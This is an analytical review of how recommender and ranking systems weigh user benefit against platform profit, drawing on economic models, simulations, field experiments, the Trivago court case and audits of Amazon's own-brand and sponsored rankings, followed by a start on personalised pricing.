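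On a job board, a recommendation succeeds only if both the job seeker and the employer are interested. Burke (2017) explains in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* that the board may also have its own aims. Suppose men are more inclined to click on highly paid jobs that they may not get. A system that learns from clicks will then show men better-paid jobs than it shows equally qualified women. To prevent this, the board has to control how salaries are distributed in its recommendations, which means departing from the recommendations that each user's clicks would produce. The board may also want minority-owned businesses to reach the best candidates as often as other businesses do. Burke notes that a platform may value, among other things, its share of any payment, satisfied customers and compliance with discrimination law.

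The roles on a job site can also be reversed. In an example from Burke and colleagues' 2025 paper, recruiters search for candidates, so the recruiters are the consumers and the job seekers are both the providers and what the system recommends. A job seeker whom the system ranks low never sees the list and may never hear about the vacancy. Asking only whether the user, here the recruiter, is well served would overlook the job seeker, who has the most at stake.

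For a feed, the platform's letter depends on whether viewing time is a fair measure of what users get out of the feed. If it is, a platform that maximises viewing time has an aggregate interest, because it gains as users gain. If people often watch things they would rather not have watched, viewing time is the platform's own goal, and Sₜ fits better. Which of these is true is disputed, and the notation cannot settle it.

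The three letters also don't cover everyone affected. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, add society, because a popular route, for example, can bring too many walkers into a wildlife reserve. They also note that roles can overlap, as on a dating site, which recommends its users to each other. Burke and colleagues add people who are affected indirectly, such as songwriters who receive royalties, or children whose teachers choose books from a recommended list.

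The scheme's main weakness for judging manipulation is that it covers little besides interests. It classifies an advertisement for kettles and an advertisement for loans aimed at people in debt the same way, as ⟨Cₚ⁻, Pₚ⁺, Sₐ⟩. Grisse's map separates them easily, but it doesn't distinguish a shop that profits from any sale from one that profits most from the €60 kettle, unless that difference makes the ranking depart from what shoppers expect.

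### Feeds of strangers, personal prices and chat assistants

Three common settings are difficult for one or both schemes.

Grisse treats a feed as related because people open it to see what their friends have posted and shared. Friends' posts are now only a small part of the largest feeds. Americans spend 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia on the company that owns both. Fewer than 15 percent of the posts that users see in Facebook's main feed are original posts from friends. Meta calls posts from accounts that a user has befriended or followed "connected content", and everything else "unconnected content". Meta's short videos, called Reels, are entirely unconnected, and Americans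 spend most of their time on Instagram watching them.

If users open the app to see their friends, most of the feed is unrelated to what they are looking for. But they may well want the strangers' videos. The court found that Meta emphasized these videos in response to consumer preferences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. If users do want them, the videos are related to what they are looking for, but only because they came to see whatever the platform would choose. Almost anything the platform shows would then count as related, so the distinction no longer helps much. It is also hard to say what criteria such users would find unexpected.

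Personalised prices pose a different problem. Suppose a shop offers the same kettle to one customer for €60 and to another for €52, based on what it knows about each. The price concerns the product the customer is looking at, so it resembles a related recommendation, but the shop has not selected or ranked anything. Grisse's question about expectations is still useful, because a customer may assume that everyone pays the same. The ⟨C, P, S⟩ scheme is less useful here, because its subscript p marks a system that uses what it knows about consumers to suit their preferences, and the scheme has no symbol for a system that uses the same knowledge to charge them more.

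Chat assistants can combine advice and advertising in a single reply. If someone asks which kettle to buy, the assistant may compare several models and recommend one whose maker has paid to appear. The recommendation is related, because it answers the question, but it is also an advertisement. Sponsored search results combine the two as well, but they appear in separate rows that can be labelled. Grisse is confident that people can resist advertisements, but this assumes that they recognise them, which is harder when the advertisement is part of a paragraph of advice.

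Her reasoning about harm-alleviating offers also fits assistants badly. A person who tells an assistant about their debts and asks what to do will not be surprised when it mentions a loan. They have had the chance to prepare that she considers important, but they may be just as desperate. Burke and colleagues expect that interactive recommendation may strongly favour consumers, who can criticise suggestions and ask for others. This seems plausible when the assistant has no stake in the answer. When it has one, what the user explains about their needs also helps it find an offer they will accept.

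### Five questions for any setting

The five questions below draw on useful tests from both schemes that do not require putting a whole platform into one category. The questions are meant for comparing settings, but they are not an established standard, and the answers do not add up to a score.

1. Whose gain is in the score?
2. What does the user expect?
3. How easily can the user resist the offer?
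4. What does the user commit?
5. Does the system know of a weakness?

The question about gain comes from the ⟨C, P, S⟩ scheme and is about what actually affects the ranking. A shop may take higher commissions from some sellers but ignore commissions when it ranks their products.

For Grisse, the central question about search results is whether the factors that determine their order are the ones a reasonable user would expect. This approach has limits, because correcting shoppers' expectations may not stop them from overpaying.

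Whether people can resist an offer depends on what it is and when it arrives, as the contrast between a kettle and a loan shows. It also depends on whether they can find an alternative.

The question about commitment comes from Grisse's qualification about subscriptions. Commitment here includes time and data as well as money and contracts. A film within a subscription costs nothing extra, but it may take two hours, and choosing it gives the service data about the viewer. The size of the commitment also matters, since spending €35 unnecessarily is a small, one-time loss, while a bad loan can take years to repay.

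The question about weakness extends Grisse's two exceptions beyond advertising. Here, a system counts as knowing about a weakness if its data let it treat people in that state differently from others, even if it has no field labelled "debt" or "stressed" and nobody at the company intended this. Such knowledge is not always harmful. A betting site that can tell when a customer is trying to stop gambling could sell them another bet, but it could also stop showing them offers.

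## How does a ranking weigh the user's interest against the platform's?

A platform can rank products by what they are worth to the user, by what it earns from them, or by some mixture of the two. A simple formula covers all of these cases:

score = (1 − w) × expected benefit to the user + w × expected income to the platform

The weight w runs from 0, where only the user's benefit counts, to 1, where only the platform's income counts. Researchers have built similar systems. The review *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) describes some "profit-aware" methods that optimise a combination of an item's profit and the user's expected interest in it.

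### Two kettles and one weight

Suppose a shopper has a 30 percent chance of buying kettle A if it comes first in the results. The buyer gains £12, the difference between the most they would have paid and the price, and the platform earns a £2 commission. Kettle B sells less often and its buyers gain less, but the platform earns a larger commission on each sale. For each kettle, the expected value to the shopper or the platform is their gain from a sale multiplied by the chance of a purchase.

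| | Chance of purchase | Benefit to buyer | Commission | Expected benefit | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | 0.30 | £12 | £2 | £3.60 | £0.60 |
| Kettle B | 0.24 | £7 | £5 | £1.68 | £1.20 |

Kettle A's score is 3.60(1 − w) + 0.60w, or 3.60 − 3.00w. Kettle B's is 1.68 − 0.48w. The scores are equal when w is about 0.76, and B ranks first when w is higher. At 0.76, the platform values a pound of its own income about three times as highly as a pound of benefit to the shopper. Putting B first reduces the shopper's benefit by £1.92 on average and brings the platform an extra £0.60.

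If a platform knew the benefit to the shopper, it would have to be quite selfish to put B first. But it can't observe that benefit, so real systems generally use predicted clicks or purchases instead. If the chance of a purchase replaces the expected benefit in the formula, B comes first once w exceeds about 0.09. The kettles are the same, but the threshold falls because purchase chances are small numbers compared with commissions in pounds. A company could therefore truthfully say that income has only a tenth of the weight in its ranking and still put B first.

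Even with a weight of zero, a ranking can fail to serve the user. Suppose a kettle C has flattering photographs, and 35 percent of shoppers would buy it, but its buyers get a benefit of only £3. Its expected benefit is £1.05, the lowest of the three, yet a system that ranks by predicted purchases would put it first.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe Bodapati's argument that a recommender system should consider what customers would do without a recommendation. This affects the income side of the formula, because if a shopper has already decided on kettle A and will find it anyway, putting it first earns the platform almost nothing extra. The platform may earn more by using the top position for something the shopper was not planning to buy.

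### What it costs to lose a customer

These figures cover a single search, but the ranking can also affect what the platform earns from later ones. Even a platform that cares only about its own income does better to show A first if showing B first would cost it more than £0.60 in expected later commission.

For example, suppose a shopper who keeps using the platform will bring it another £20 in commission. Showing B first then loses the platform money if it makes the shopper more than 3 percentage points less likely to stay. Only 24 percent of shoppers buy B. To reach that threshold if nobody else is put off, about one in eight of those buyers would have to leave for good because of their purchase. That seems unlikely if the kettle works, because its buyers are £7 better off than they would be without it and may not know what they missed.

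The threat of losing customers protects people more when they buy often and can judge what they bought. Someone who orders bad takeaway through an app will notice within weeks, but someone who buys a kettle may not need another for ten years.

### Why platforms make people search longer

A platform can also profit from a poor ranking without selling anyone a worse product. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) analyses search diversion, in which an intermediary gets people to search more than they would like. Supermarkets do this when they put bread and milk at the back, so that customers walk past other products to reach them.

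In their model, a platform gives shoppers access to two stores. Each shopper would prefer one of the stores but does not know which. The platform does know, and sends shoppers to their preferred store first with probability q. Every visit takes the shopper some time and effort and earns the platform some money. Shoppers who reach their preferred store first will often stop there. If they reach the other store first, they look around, perhaps buy something, and then go on to the one they prefer, so the platform earns from both visits. However, shoppers know q in advance, and if it is low, those who most dislike searching stay away. The platform therefore has to choose between attracting more visitors and earning more from each.

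In an invented example, a visit to the preferred store is worth 80p to the shopper and a visit to the other store 20p, before the cost of searching, which varies evenly across shoppers from nothing to £1 per visit. Shoppers can visit both stores. The platform earns 60p from a visit to the preferred store and £1.20 from a visit to the other. If it always sends people to the preferred store first, 80 percent of potential shoppers come, and it earns 72p per potential shopper. If it recommends stores at random, only 60 percent come, a quarter fewer, but it earns 84p per potential shopper, about 17 percent more.

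The result depends on which store pays the platform more. If the platform earned £1.20 from the store a user prefers and 60p from the other, it would earn the most by sending every user to the store they prefer. Hagiu and Jullien expect diversion to be worst where what people came for earns little, as in fashion magazines, where the profit comes from advertising and readers struggle to find the articles.

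They also identify two motives involving the stores. If the platform charges every store the same fee, the less popular one may not join unless the platform sends it extra visitors. Diversion can also push prices down, because a store that receives more lukewarm shoppers has to charge less to sell to them. In the basic model, shoppers are always best off without diversion, but they could gain from some of it if it brought in more stores or lowered prices enough.

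The model probably understates the harm in the kettle case. In the model, diverted shoppers still reach the store they prefer, so they lose only time and effort. But someone who buys kettle B is unlikely to buy kettle A as well.

### When the platform owns one of the sellers

de Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, consider an intermediary that owns one of two competing sellers. Some consumers can compare the offers themselves, while others rely on the intermediary's advice. The intermediary steers those who are close to indifferent towards its own seller. The effect on consumers depends partly on what the favoured seller does with its larger audience.

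If sellers compete mainly on price, the favoured seller can charge more because it has more customers who will come to it regardless. De Cornière and Taylor call this "conflict", because the seller earns more per customer by offering a worse deal. Bias then always harms consumers as a group, because more of them end up with the seller that suits them less, and that seller also offers less value.

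Under "congruence", a seller that earns more per customer also offers customers more. Free websites funded by advertising are an example if advertisers pay more to appear beside better articles. An article costs the same to write however many people read it, so a site that expects more readers has more reason to pay for good writing. Bias can then benefit consumers overall if improving quality is cheap enough and the sites are close substitutes.

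Many shops compete on both price and quality. In one version of the model, the outcome depends on C, which measures how steeply the cost of quality rises, and t, which measures how different the sellers seem to consumers. Payoffs are congruent if C × t is below ½ and in conflict if it is above. Even under congruence, consumers gain from bias only if C × t is low enough for the better quality to outweigh the poorer matches. Self-preferencing therefore does not always hurt shoppers, but a platform that favours its own kettle and then raises the price is a clear case of conflict.

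The disadvantaged seller can't end the bias by paying the intermediary to be fair, because the bias raises the favoured seller's profits by more than it lowers the rival's.

### Do competition and reputation help?

Competition forces platforms to rank honestly in the simplest case that Hagiu and Jullien discuss, where stores sell through every platform, shoppers use only one, and the platforms are otherwise identical. Each platform then has to offer shoppers the best possible search or lose them.

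When platforms are less similar, competition can lead them to divert users to advertising more. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, compare a monopoly with two competing platforms that show users advertising before the content they want. If users see the platforms as close substitutes, competition reduces diversion. If the platforms are moderately different, they can divert users more than a monopoly would, because users are harder to win over and each platform may do better by earning more from those it has. If the platforms are very different, they barely compete, and each behaves like a monopoly.

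Competition between two platforms leaves diversion at the monopoly level when users visit both and the platforms compete only for an advertiser's exclusive business. Charging users for access reduces diversion, because people will pay more for a service that wastes less of their time. Hagiu and Jullien contrast the moderate advertising on the New York Times website, which charged for subscriptions, with the highly intrusive advertising on the free Forbes site.

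These results assume that people know how much a platform diverts them before they decide to use it, for instance from reviews or word of mouth. If a platform could secretly change its ranking after people had arrived, it would divert them as much as possible. Users would come to expect this, and fewer would visit. A platform can therefore benefit from a reputation for good rankings, but only if people can tell when the rankings get worse. The models also assume that shoppers' expectations are correct on average, so real shoppers who take the first kettle listed as the shop's honest recommendation are less well protected than the models suggest.

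### What happens when platforms add profit to the score

Most research on profit-aware recommendation tests algorithms on existing data. *Maximizing profit using recommender systems* (2009) proposed adjusting the output of any ordinary recommender system for each item's profitability while keeping the recommendations accurate. In *Value-Aware Recommendation*, De Biasio instead built profit into the training of four widely used families of algorithms. The resulting lists were more profitable than those from ordinary versions and still relevant to users. But tests on past data cannot show whether customers would lose confidence in the new lists, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that most work in this area looks only at the short term.

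*Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, 2022) simulates the longer-term effects of recommendations. The simulation had 610 artificial consumers, based on real film ratings, and 9,742 films, each assigned a random profit. At each of 1,000 steps, the provider recommended ten films to every consumer, who could buy one. A film counted as a good experience if it was roughly among the best quarter of those the consumer had not yet seen. Good experiences raised a consumer's trust, bad ones lowered it, and consumers with less trust bought less often.

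The provider ranked films by a formula like the one above, with predicted ratings as the measure of benefit. Ranking by profit alone (w = 1) earned a lot at first, but trust soon collapsed. By the end, the provider had earned about 26 percent less than it would have by ranking by consumer benefit alone (w = 0). The mixed rankings, w = 0.1 and w = 0.5, did best, each earning about 20 percent more than w = 0.

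With w = 0.1, consumers trusted the provider about as much as when it ignored profit altogether (w = 0). With w = 0.5, trust was much lower and kept falling. A company that looked only at its total profit would have seen little difference between the two settings. But when consumers also shared their opinions on social media and relied heavily on what others posted, the profit advantage over w = 0 shrank to about 9 percent for w = 0.5, while it stayed at about 20 percent for w = 0.1.

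The exact percentages are not very informative about real shops, partly because they vary with the simulation's setup. Ranking by profit alone cost the provider 26 percent in the runs without social media, but between 8 and 17 percent in the runs with it. More importantly, Ghanem and colleagues assumed that bad recommendations destroy trust and that consumers have hundreds of chances to learn. The simulation shows what would follow from these assumptions, but it cannot show that they hold for real consumers.

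Evidence from real customers is more reassuring for companies. *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised field experiment that compared a profit-based recommender with one that considered only the content of the products. The profit-based version earned the company more, and customers used it and bought from it at the same rate. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in trust. *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations* (2016), by three of the same four researchers, reported similar results. Balancing accuracy against profit increased purchases and did not affect trust.

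The field results fit the early part of the simulation, in which rankings that included profit earned more before trust had time to fall. They also fit the long-run result for w = 0.1, in which trust barely fell. A single survey at the end of an experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it does not track trust over time. Customers in such a survey also judge the recommendations they saw, and may not know what a ranking without profit would have offered them.

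More field evidence may be slow to appear. Jannach and Zanker point out that people would trust recommender systems less if they suspected deliberate bias, which gives companies a reason not to publish such experiments. Stable trust benefits the platform, but it is only weak evidence that users are getting a fair ranking. If the platform shows kettle B first and shoppers don't mind, it still earns an extra £0.60 per search while they lose £1.92.

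## Do shop and travel rankings lead buyers to worse deals?

Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, chose its most prominent offers with a score much like the one in the kettle example. Many of the details became public through a court case that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, brought against the company in 2018. Harm to buyers is easier to identify in this case because Trivago was comparing offers for the same hotel. When a shop puts a €60 kettle above a €25 one, the more expensive kettle may well be better, but there is usually less reason to pay more for a night in the same hotel.

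### Trivago's top offer

Trivago's television advertisements promised Australians their "ideal hotel for the best price". A search for a city returned a list of hotels with prices from several booking sites. For each hotel, Trivago showed one price in large green type, three others beside it in smaller type, and the rest behind a "More Deals" button.

Booking sites paid Trivago for each click on their offers, whether or not the user went on to book. They bid for position, and Trivago told them that higher bids made a prominent place more likely. Trivago did not display offers with bids below a minimum. Its algorithm scored each remaining offer, mainly on the price, the bid and an adjustment to the bid that Trivago linked to the quality of the booking site's page. The offer with the highest score went on top. These details come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment dismissing Trivago's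 appeal, *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020).

The two sides' experts disagreed about how much the bids mattered. The ACCC's expert trained a model to predict which offer would come top, and found that the bid had a relative importance of 53 to 59 percent and the price no more than 1 percent. Trivago's expert changed one factor at a time in the algorithm itself, and put the price at 46 to 60 percent and the bid at 34 to 45 percent. The trial judge saw no need to choose between them because they had answered different questions. Both could be right if the prices for a hotel barely differ, because the bids then determine which offer comes top even if the algorithm gives price a heavy weight. Prices were often this close at Trivago, where the top offer was within 1 percent of the cheapest in 63 percent of listings.

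The experts agreed on the results. In 66.8 percent of listings, the top offer was more expensive than the cheapest one. In 95.9 percent of those cases, the booking site with the top offer had also bid more than the site with the cheapest. Most price differences were small, and in 88.7 percent of all listings the top offer was within 10 percent of the cheapest.

Small price differences add up over many bookings. Trivago users clicked on offers about 111 million times between December 2016 and September 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). The top offer received 93 percent of the clicks, and about 57 million clicks went to a top offer that was not the cheapest. Trivago and the ACCC jointly estimated that people who booked through those offers paid about A$37 million more than they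 would have paid for the cheapest offers, or about A$30 million more after cancellations. Where Trivago could track bookings, about 3 percent of clicks led to one. If that rate held generally, the average overpayment was a little over A$20 per booking.

Trivago earned A$53–58 million more from these clicks than it would have if users had clicked on the cheapest offers. This is more than buyers overpaid. Booking sites paid the extra fees, including fees for the many clicks that led to no booking.

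The overpayment is direct evidence that buyers lost money, although the amount is uncertain. Trivago could not determine exactly which room and extras came with each offer, so some people who paid more may have got a better room or free cancellation. But the court found that in many cases the top offer had no advantage to make up for its higher price. Trivago also displayed a higher price in red above the top offer, which made the top offer look like a saving. According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, Trivago was often comparing a standard room with a luxury room in the same hotel.

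The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million, and Trivago argued for no more than A$15 million. In April 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. It also prohibited Trivago for five years from presenting a top offer as the cheapest, or as better in some other way, when it was not. The order did not prohibit Trivago from using bids in its ranking. Trivago's offence was misleading people about what the top offer was, which is close to Grisse's objection to search results that secretly depend on criteria users do not expect.

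### How much does position matter?

Neither the 93 percent figure nor the one for Amazon's featured offer shows how much position mattered. Measuring that requires putting products in a random order.

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel agency Expedia listed hotels at random instead of in its usual order for about a third of the searches in a set of 166,036. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used the data to separate the effect of a hotel's position from that of its quality. In the random lists, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the first five positions than on a similar hotel in position 21 or lower. For positions six to ten, the difference was just under 3 points.

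Once people had clicked on a hotel, however, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. A high position gets people to look at a hotel, but they then seem to judge it on its merits. In Expedia's usual order, people who clicked on a hotel were more likely to book it if it ranked higher, presumably because Expedia had put hotels that people liked near the top. A study based only on the usual order would therefore exaggerate the effect of position. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92, while earlier estimates from studies without random ordering were as high as $35.

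People might click on the first few hotels because they expect them to be better, or because looking further takes effort. Ursu distinguished between these explanations using advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which Expedia placed in positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 of most lists. An advertisement in position 5 moved Expedia's fifth-ranked hotel down to position 6. Its ranking among the hotels hadn't changed, so users had no reason to think less of it, but they clicked on it less often. Ursu concludes that position affects clicks by changing how much effort it takes to find a hotel.

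This complicates the claim that rankings manipulate people by making them mistake first place for a sign of quality. If Ursu is right, many people click on the first hotel only to save themselves trouble. They can still end up with a worse deal, because they may never see the better hotel further down. Telling them how the site ranks hotels would not help much, since the better hotel would be just as far down the page.

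The data include only searches in which someone clicked on at least one hotel, so they leave out people who gave up without clicking, perhaps because the random list was so unhelpful. Expedia also deliberately overrepresented searches that led to bookings.

### Can the most profitable order suit buyers?

A travel site that takes a percentage of each booking may not profit from putting expensive hotels first, even though it earns more when someone books one. *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) uses the same Expedia data to show why.

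Suppose hotel A costs $100 and hotel B costs $150, and the site is deciding which to put first. If the top position brings either hotel two extra bookings per hundred searches, moving B to the top adds $300 in bookings for B and loses $200 for A. The site gains. But if the top position brings A four extra bookings and B only two, the same move adds $300 and loses $400. In general, moving B above A changes total revenue by

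p(B) × d(B) − p(A) × d(A),

where p is a hotel's price and d is the number of extra bookings it gets from being first. The expensive hotel should come first only if its higher price outweighs any difference in how strongly buyers respond.

Greminger found that cheaper hotels, and hotels with other attractive features, gained more from a high position. In a model based on these data, rankings designed to maximise revenue raised it by up to 14.9 percent compared with a random order. They also made consumers up to 0.92 percent better off, nearly as much as the ranking that was best for consumers (0.98 percent).

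This is the best evidence here that a commercial ranking can be good for buyers, but the result depends on how the site earns money. Greminger assumes a site gets the same percentage from every hotel. If some hotels pay a higher rate, or if booking sites bid for clicks as they did at Trivago, the most profitable hotel for the site may no longer be one that many people want to book.

Findings also differ on which hotels gain most from being listed first. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* reports that hotels with lower customer ratings are more likely to benefit from appearing at the top of the screen, which would make it easier for a site to sell people worse hotels. Greminger's result seems more reliable here because it uses lists that Expedia had put in random order. The other study also ran randomised experiments on personalised rankings, and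 found that people who could adjust the ranking themselves clicked more but bought less. This reduced the site's revenue, which gives a site a financial reason not to let users control the order. The study attributes the drop in purchases to information overload.

### Amazon's own brands

Unlike Expedia, Amazon also ranks its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company in September 2023. The commission claims that Amazon biases its search results towards its own products over others it knows are of better quality (Waldfogel, 2024). Amazon denies that its practices harm shoppers and says they have brought lower prices, more choice and faster delivery.

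Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what 184 frequent Amazon shoppers saw in 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands made up only 1.3 percent of the results. Where they appeared, they had an average price of $26, compared with $38 for other products, and more than twice as many reviews. They ranked about four places higher than similar products, even after the researchers allowed for price, reviews, delivery and how well the product matched the search. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no clear advantage of this kind.

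Waldfogel's *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* found a much larger gap in over 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites. Amazon's own products ranked 24 places better on average, though the comparison adjusted only for basic product characteristics. The gap narrowed shortly after the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which bans it from favouring its own products. The timing suggests that at least part of the gap was Amazon's choice.

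These audits show that rival sellers get less attention than they would if they were Amazon, but not that shoppers get worse products. The disadvantage may have an innocent explanation, because Amazon knows how often people click on and buy each product, and the researchers do not. Farronato and colleagues say that this information could justify Amazon's higher positions, and that their findings do not necessarily mean the ranking hurts consumers.

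To find out whether it does, the same researchers ran an experiment in 2023, described in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025). They asked 1,579 people to choose six household products on Amazon, such as batteries, socks and paper towels. They bought one in three participants a product that person had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one randomly selected group and hid the same number of products at random from another. A third group saw the normal site.

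People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with about the same prices and star ratings as those everyone else chose, but with fewer reviews. They did not search longer or turn to other online shops. At first sight, this suggests that Amazon's brands make little difference to anyone.

The researchers then used people's choices to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. In their model, removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.4 percent, or 17 cents per search, while removing the same number of products at random would reduce it by 3 percent. They also moved Amazon's brands down six places, to cancel out the advantage they had measured in the new data. Consumer surplus fell by 0.3 percent, about one cent per search, when it should have risen if self-preferencing were hurting shoppers.

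Farronato and colleagues explain this by differences in taste. The average shopper does not especially value Amazon's brands, but some shoppers like them a lot and benefit from finding them quickly, while others can scroll past them. A platform's high profit on a product is also weak evidence that it steers buyers to worse deals. In the model, Amazon's brands cost $3.69 less to supply than other products in the same search, so Amazon can charge less than its rivals and still make a good profit.

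The estimates cover only the short run. They allow other sellers to change their prices, but not to leave the market or stop developing new products, which are the most likely ways for harm to rivals to become harm to shoppers. The participants all shopped on computers, where scrolling past a few products is easier than on a phone. The model's assumption about how strongly buyers respond to prices comes from a survey of sellers. One of the three researchers, Andrey Fradkin, has worked at Amazon since August 2025, after the team had completed the research and analysis.

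The best available experiment finds no loss to buyers from where Amazon ranks its own brands, at least for ordinary household goods. The ranking may still be unfair to other sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) try to account for both groups by calling a ranking biased if another order would benefit either buyers or sellers without harming the other group. But a ranking that heavily favours sellers could still count as unbiased, so the definition does not settle whether buyers are getting a good deal.

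### Sponsored results

Sponsored products get a bigger advantage on Amazon than its own brands do. In the 2023 audit by Farronato and colleagues, sponsored products appeared about 6.5 places higher than similar unsponsored ones. They are also far more common than Amazon's brands. In searches that included any of Amazon's brands, about 23 percent of the other products were sponsored.

There is a reasonable argument that paid placement helps buyers. A seller who pays for every click loses money unless enough visitors buy. Returns and bad reviews also make it hard for a seller with a disappointing product to keep paying. On this view, the highest bidders tend to sell products people want, so a sponsored position signals quality. Paid placement can also help a good new product that would otherwise rank low because it has no sales history.

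The evidence from Amazon does not fit this argument well. In the later experiment by Farronato and colleagues, about 28 percent of the products people chose were sponsored. But using a model, the researchers estimated that shoppers were less likely to choose a sponsored product than an otherwise similar one in the same position, a difference equivalent to a price increase of about $2 on products that cost around $20. Shoppers may distrust the "Sponsored" label, or the products may be worse in ways the researchers could not measure. In either case, people chose the sponsored products partly because of their position.

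This suggests that sponsored results may cost buyers more than self-preferencing does, since they are more numerous, get a bigger boost and appeal less to shoppers. It does not prove that buyers lose, because the researchers did not estimate what would happen if Amazon removed sponsorship. Sellers who no longer paid for advertising might lower their prices or keep the savings. The signalling argument fails more clearly at Trivago, where a booking site's high bid could not indicate the hotel's quality because all the offers were for the same hotel.

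### The featured offer

Amazon's featured offer, or "buy box", resembles Trivago's top offer. The competing offers are for the same product, so a buyer who paid more without getting better delivery or service would clearly be worse off.

One dispute about Amazon's featured offer is whether the company favours its own retail offers, or those from sellers who use its delivery service, over cheaper ones. Amazon says it judges all offers by the same criteria, including delivery as well as price. If so, a more expensive featured offer may be worth the extra money to a buyer who needs an item tomorrow, but not to one who can wait a week.

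The other dispute concerns Amazon's policy of not featuring an offer when a competing store sells the same product for less. Amazon defends the policy as protection for shoppers, but the Federal Trade Commission argues in its lawsuit that the policy discourages sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere.

Both effects are possible. Suppose a seller charges €25 for a kettle on Amazon and pays a 10 percent fee, which leaves €22.50. It could charge €23 on a site with no fee and earn slightly more. But if it would then lose the featured position on Amazon, it has to lower its Amazon price or give up the discount. If it lowers the price to match, Amazon's customers gain €2. If it gives up the discount, people who would have bought from the other site lose €2, and Amazon's customers see nothing wrong because €25 is now the lowest price anywhere. Comparing offers on Amazon's own page would not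 reveal this loss. The commission's argument therefore depends on how sellers set prices across the whole market, which is much harder to establish than what Trivago did with its listings.

### Related products and displayed ratings

Rows such as "similar items" and "others also bought" probably affect fewer purchases than search results do. In the 2023 audit, 46.5 percent of shoppers' visits to product pages came from search results. The next most common source was links from other websites, at 11.2 percent, so rows of related products must have accounted for less.

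The experiment on Amazon's brands is also a rough, unplanned test of these rows. In both groups with hidden products, the extension also removed comparison tables and "frequently bought together" suggestions from product pages. Participants shopped for some personal care products, such as toothpaste, where Amazon had no brands to hide, so the missing tables and suggestions were the main difference from the normal site. The researchers found no effect on the price, star rating or other measured features of what people chose in this category.

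That is mildly reassuring about recommendations of similar items, which mostly help people compare. It provides little evidence about accessories, because each task asked for a single product. "Frequently bought together" suggestions may lead someone who came for a phone to also buy a case and a screen protector they would not have missed. An experiment would have to track total spending and later regret to detect that.

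For sellers, the main concern is that recommendations based on past purchases keep sending people to products that already sell well. *Risks of e-commerce Recommender Systems* (Kathriarachchi, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reviews research which found that collaborative filtering reduces the diversity of sales. This hurts makers of obscure products. Buyers lose only if they would have preferred one of those products and never come across it.

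Displayed ratings can affect buyers more directly, by changing how much they are willing to pay. In two experiments published in 2018, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people recommendation ratings for songs and asked how much they would pay for them. In the first, the researchers assigned the ratings at random. In the second, they took a real system's predictions of how much each person would like a song and deliberately added errors. In both, people were willing to pay more for songs with higher displayed ratings, even though the differences did not reflect their tastes.

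Inflated ratings clearly harm buyers by leading them to pay more for songs they like no better. They change how people judge a product, whereas a ranking changes which hotels people look at and leaves them able to judge each one after clicking on it. On Noggle's account, a platform that deliberately inflated ratings would be manipulating people, because it would be giving them a false belief about how much they will enjoy something.

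The experiments show that false ratings can raise what people will pay, but they do not show that any shop falsifies its ratings. They apply most directly to services that predict how much a particular person will like something. Amazon's stars summarise what other customers thought, and fake reviews are the more obvious threat to them. A system's mistakes can persist even when nobody falsifies the ratings. *Overcoming Hazards of E-commerce Recommender Systems for Social Good* (Kathriarachchi, Alam and Rashid, 2026) lists anchoring as a hazard to shoppers, meaning that the rating people see influences the rating they later give. If a system predicts four and a half stars for a mediocre song, some listeners will rate it higher than they would have otherwise, and their ratings will then be used as evidence that the prediction was right.

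## Who pays more when prices and discounts are personalised?

Trivago and Amazon influenced what people paid by choosing which offers to show first, but two people who clicked on the same offer normally saw the same price. A shop can also use data about its customers to charge them different prices for the same product. In the studies that measure this most directly, most buyers would pay less under personalised pricing than under the most profitable single price, but the rest would pay so much more that buyers as a group would be worse off.

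### Four reasons for a different price

People often confuse four practices, only two of which normally depend on who the shopper is.

| Practice | What the shop does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand-based pricing | Changes the price for everyone as demand or supply changes | The kettle costs €65 before Christmas and €55 in January |
| Random price test | Shows different prices to groups chosen by chance | Half of shoppers see €58 and half see €62 |
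| Personalised pricing | Sets a price or discount for one person from data about that person | One shopper sees €60, and another, who has twice left the kettle in the basket, sees €52 |
| Price steering | Keeps each product's price the same for all but shows some people dearer products first | One shopper sees the €60 kettle first and another sees the €25 one |

Coupons count as personalised pricing if the shop uses personal data to decide who gets them. Suppose a kettle costs €60 and the shop sends an €8 voucher only to people it thinks would not otherwise buy. They pay €52 and everyone else pays €60, just as if the shop had shown the two groups different prices. The shop might have set a lower price for everyone if it could not send vouchers, so the discount may be less generous than it sounds.

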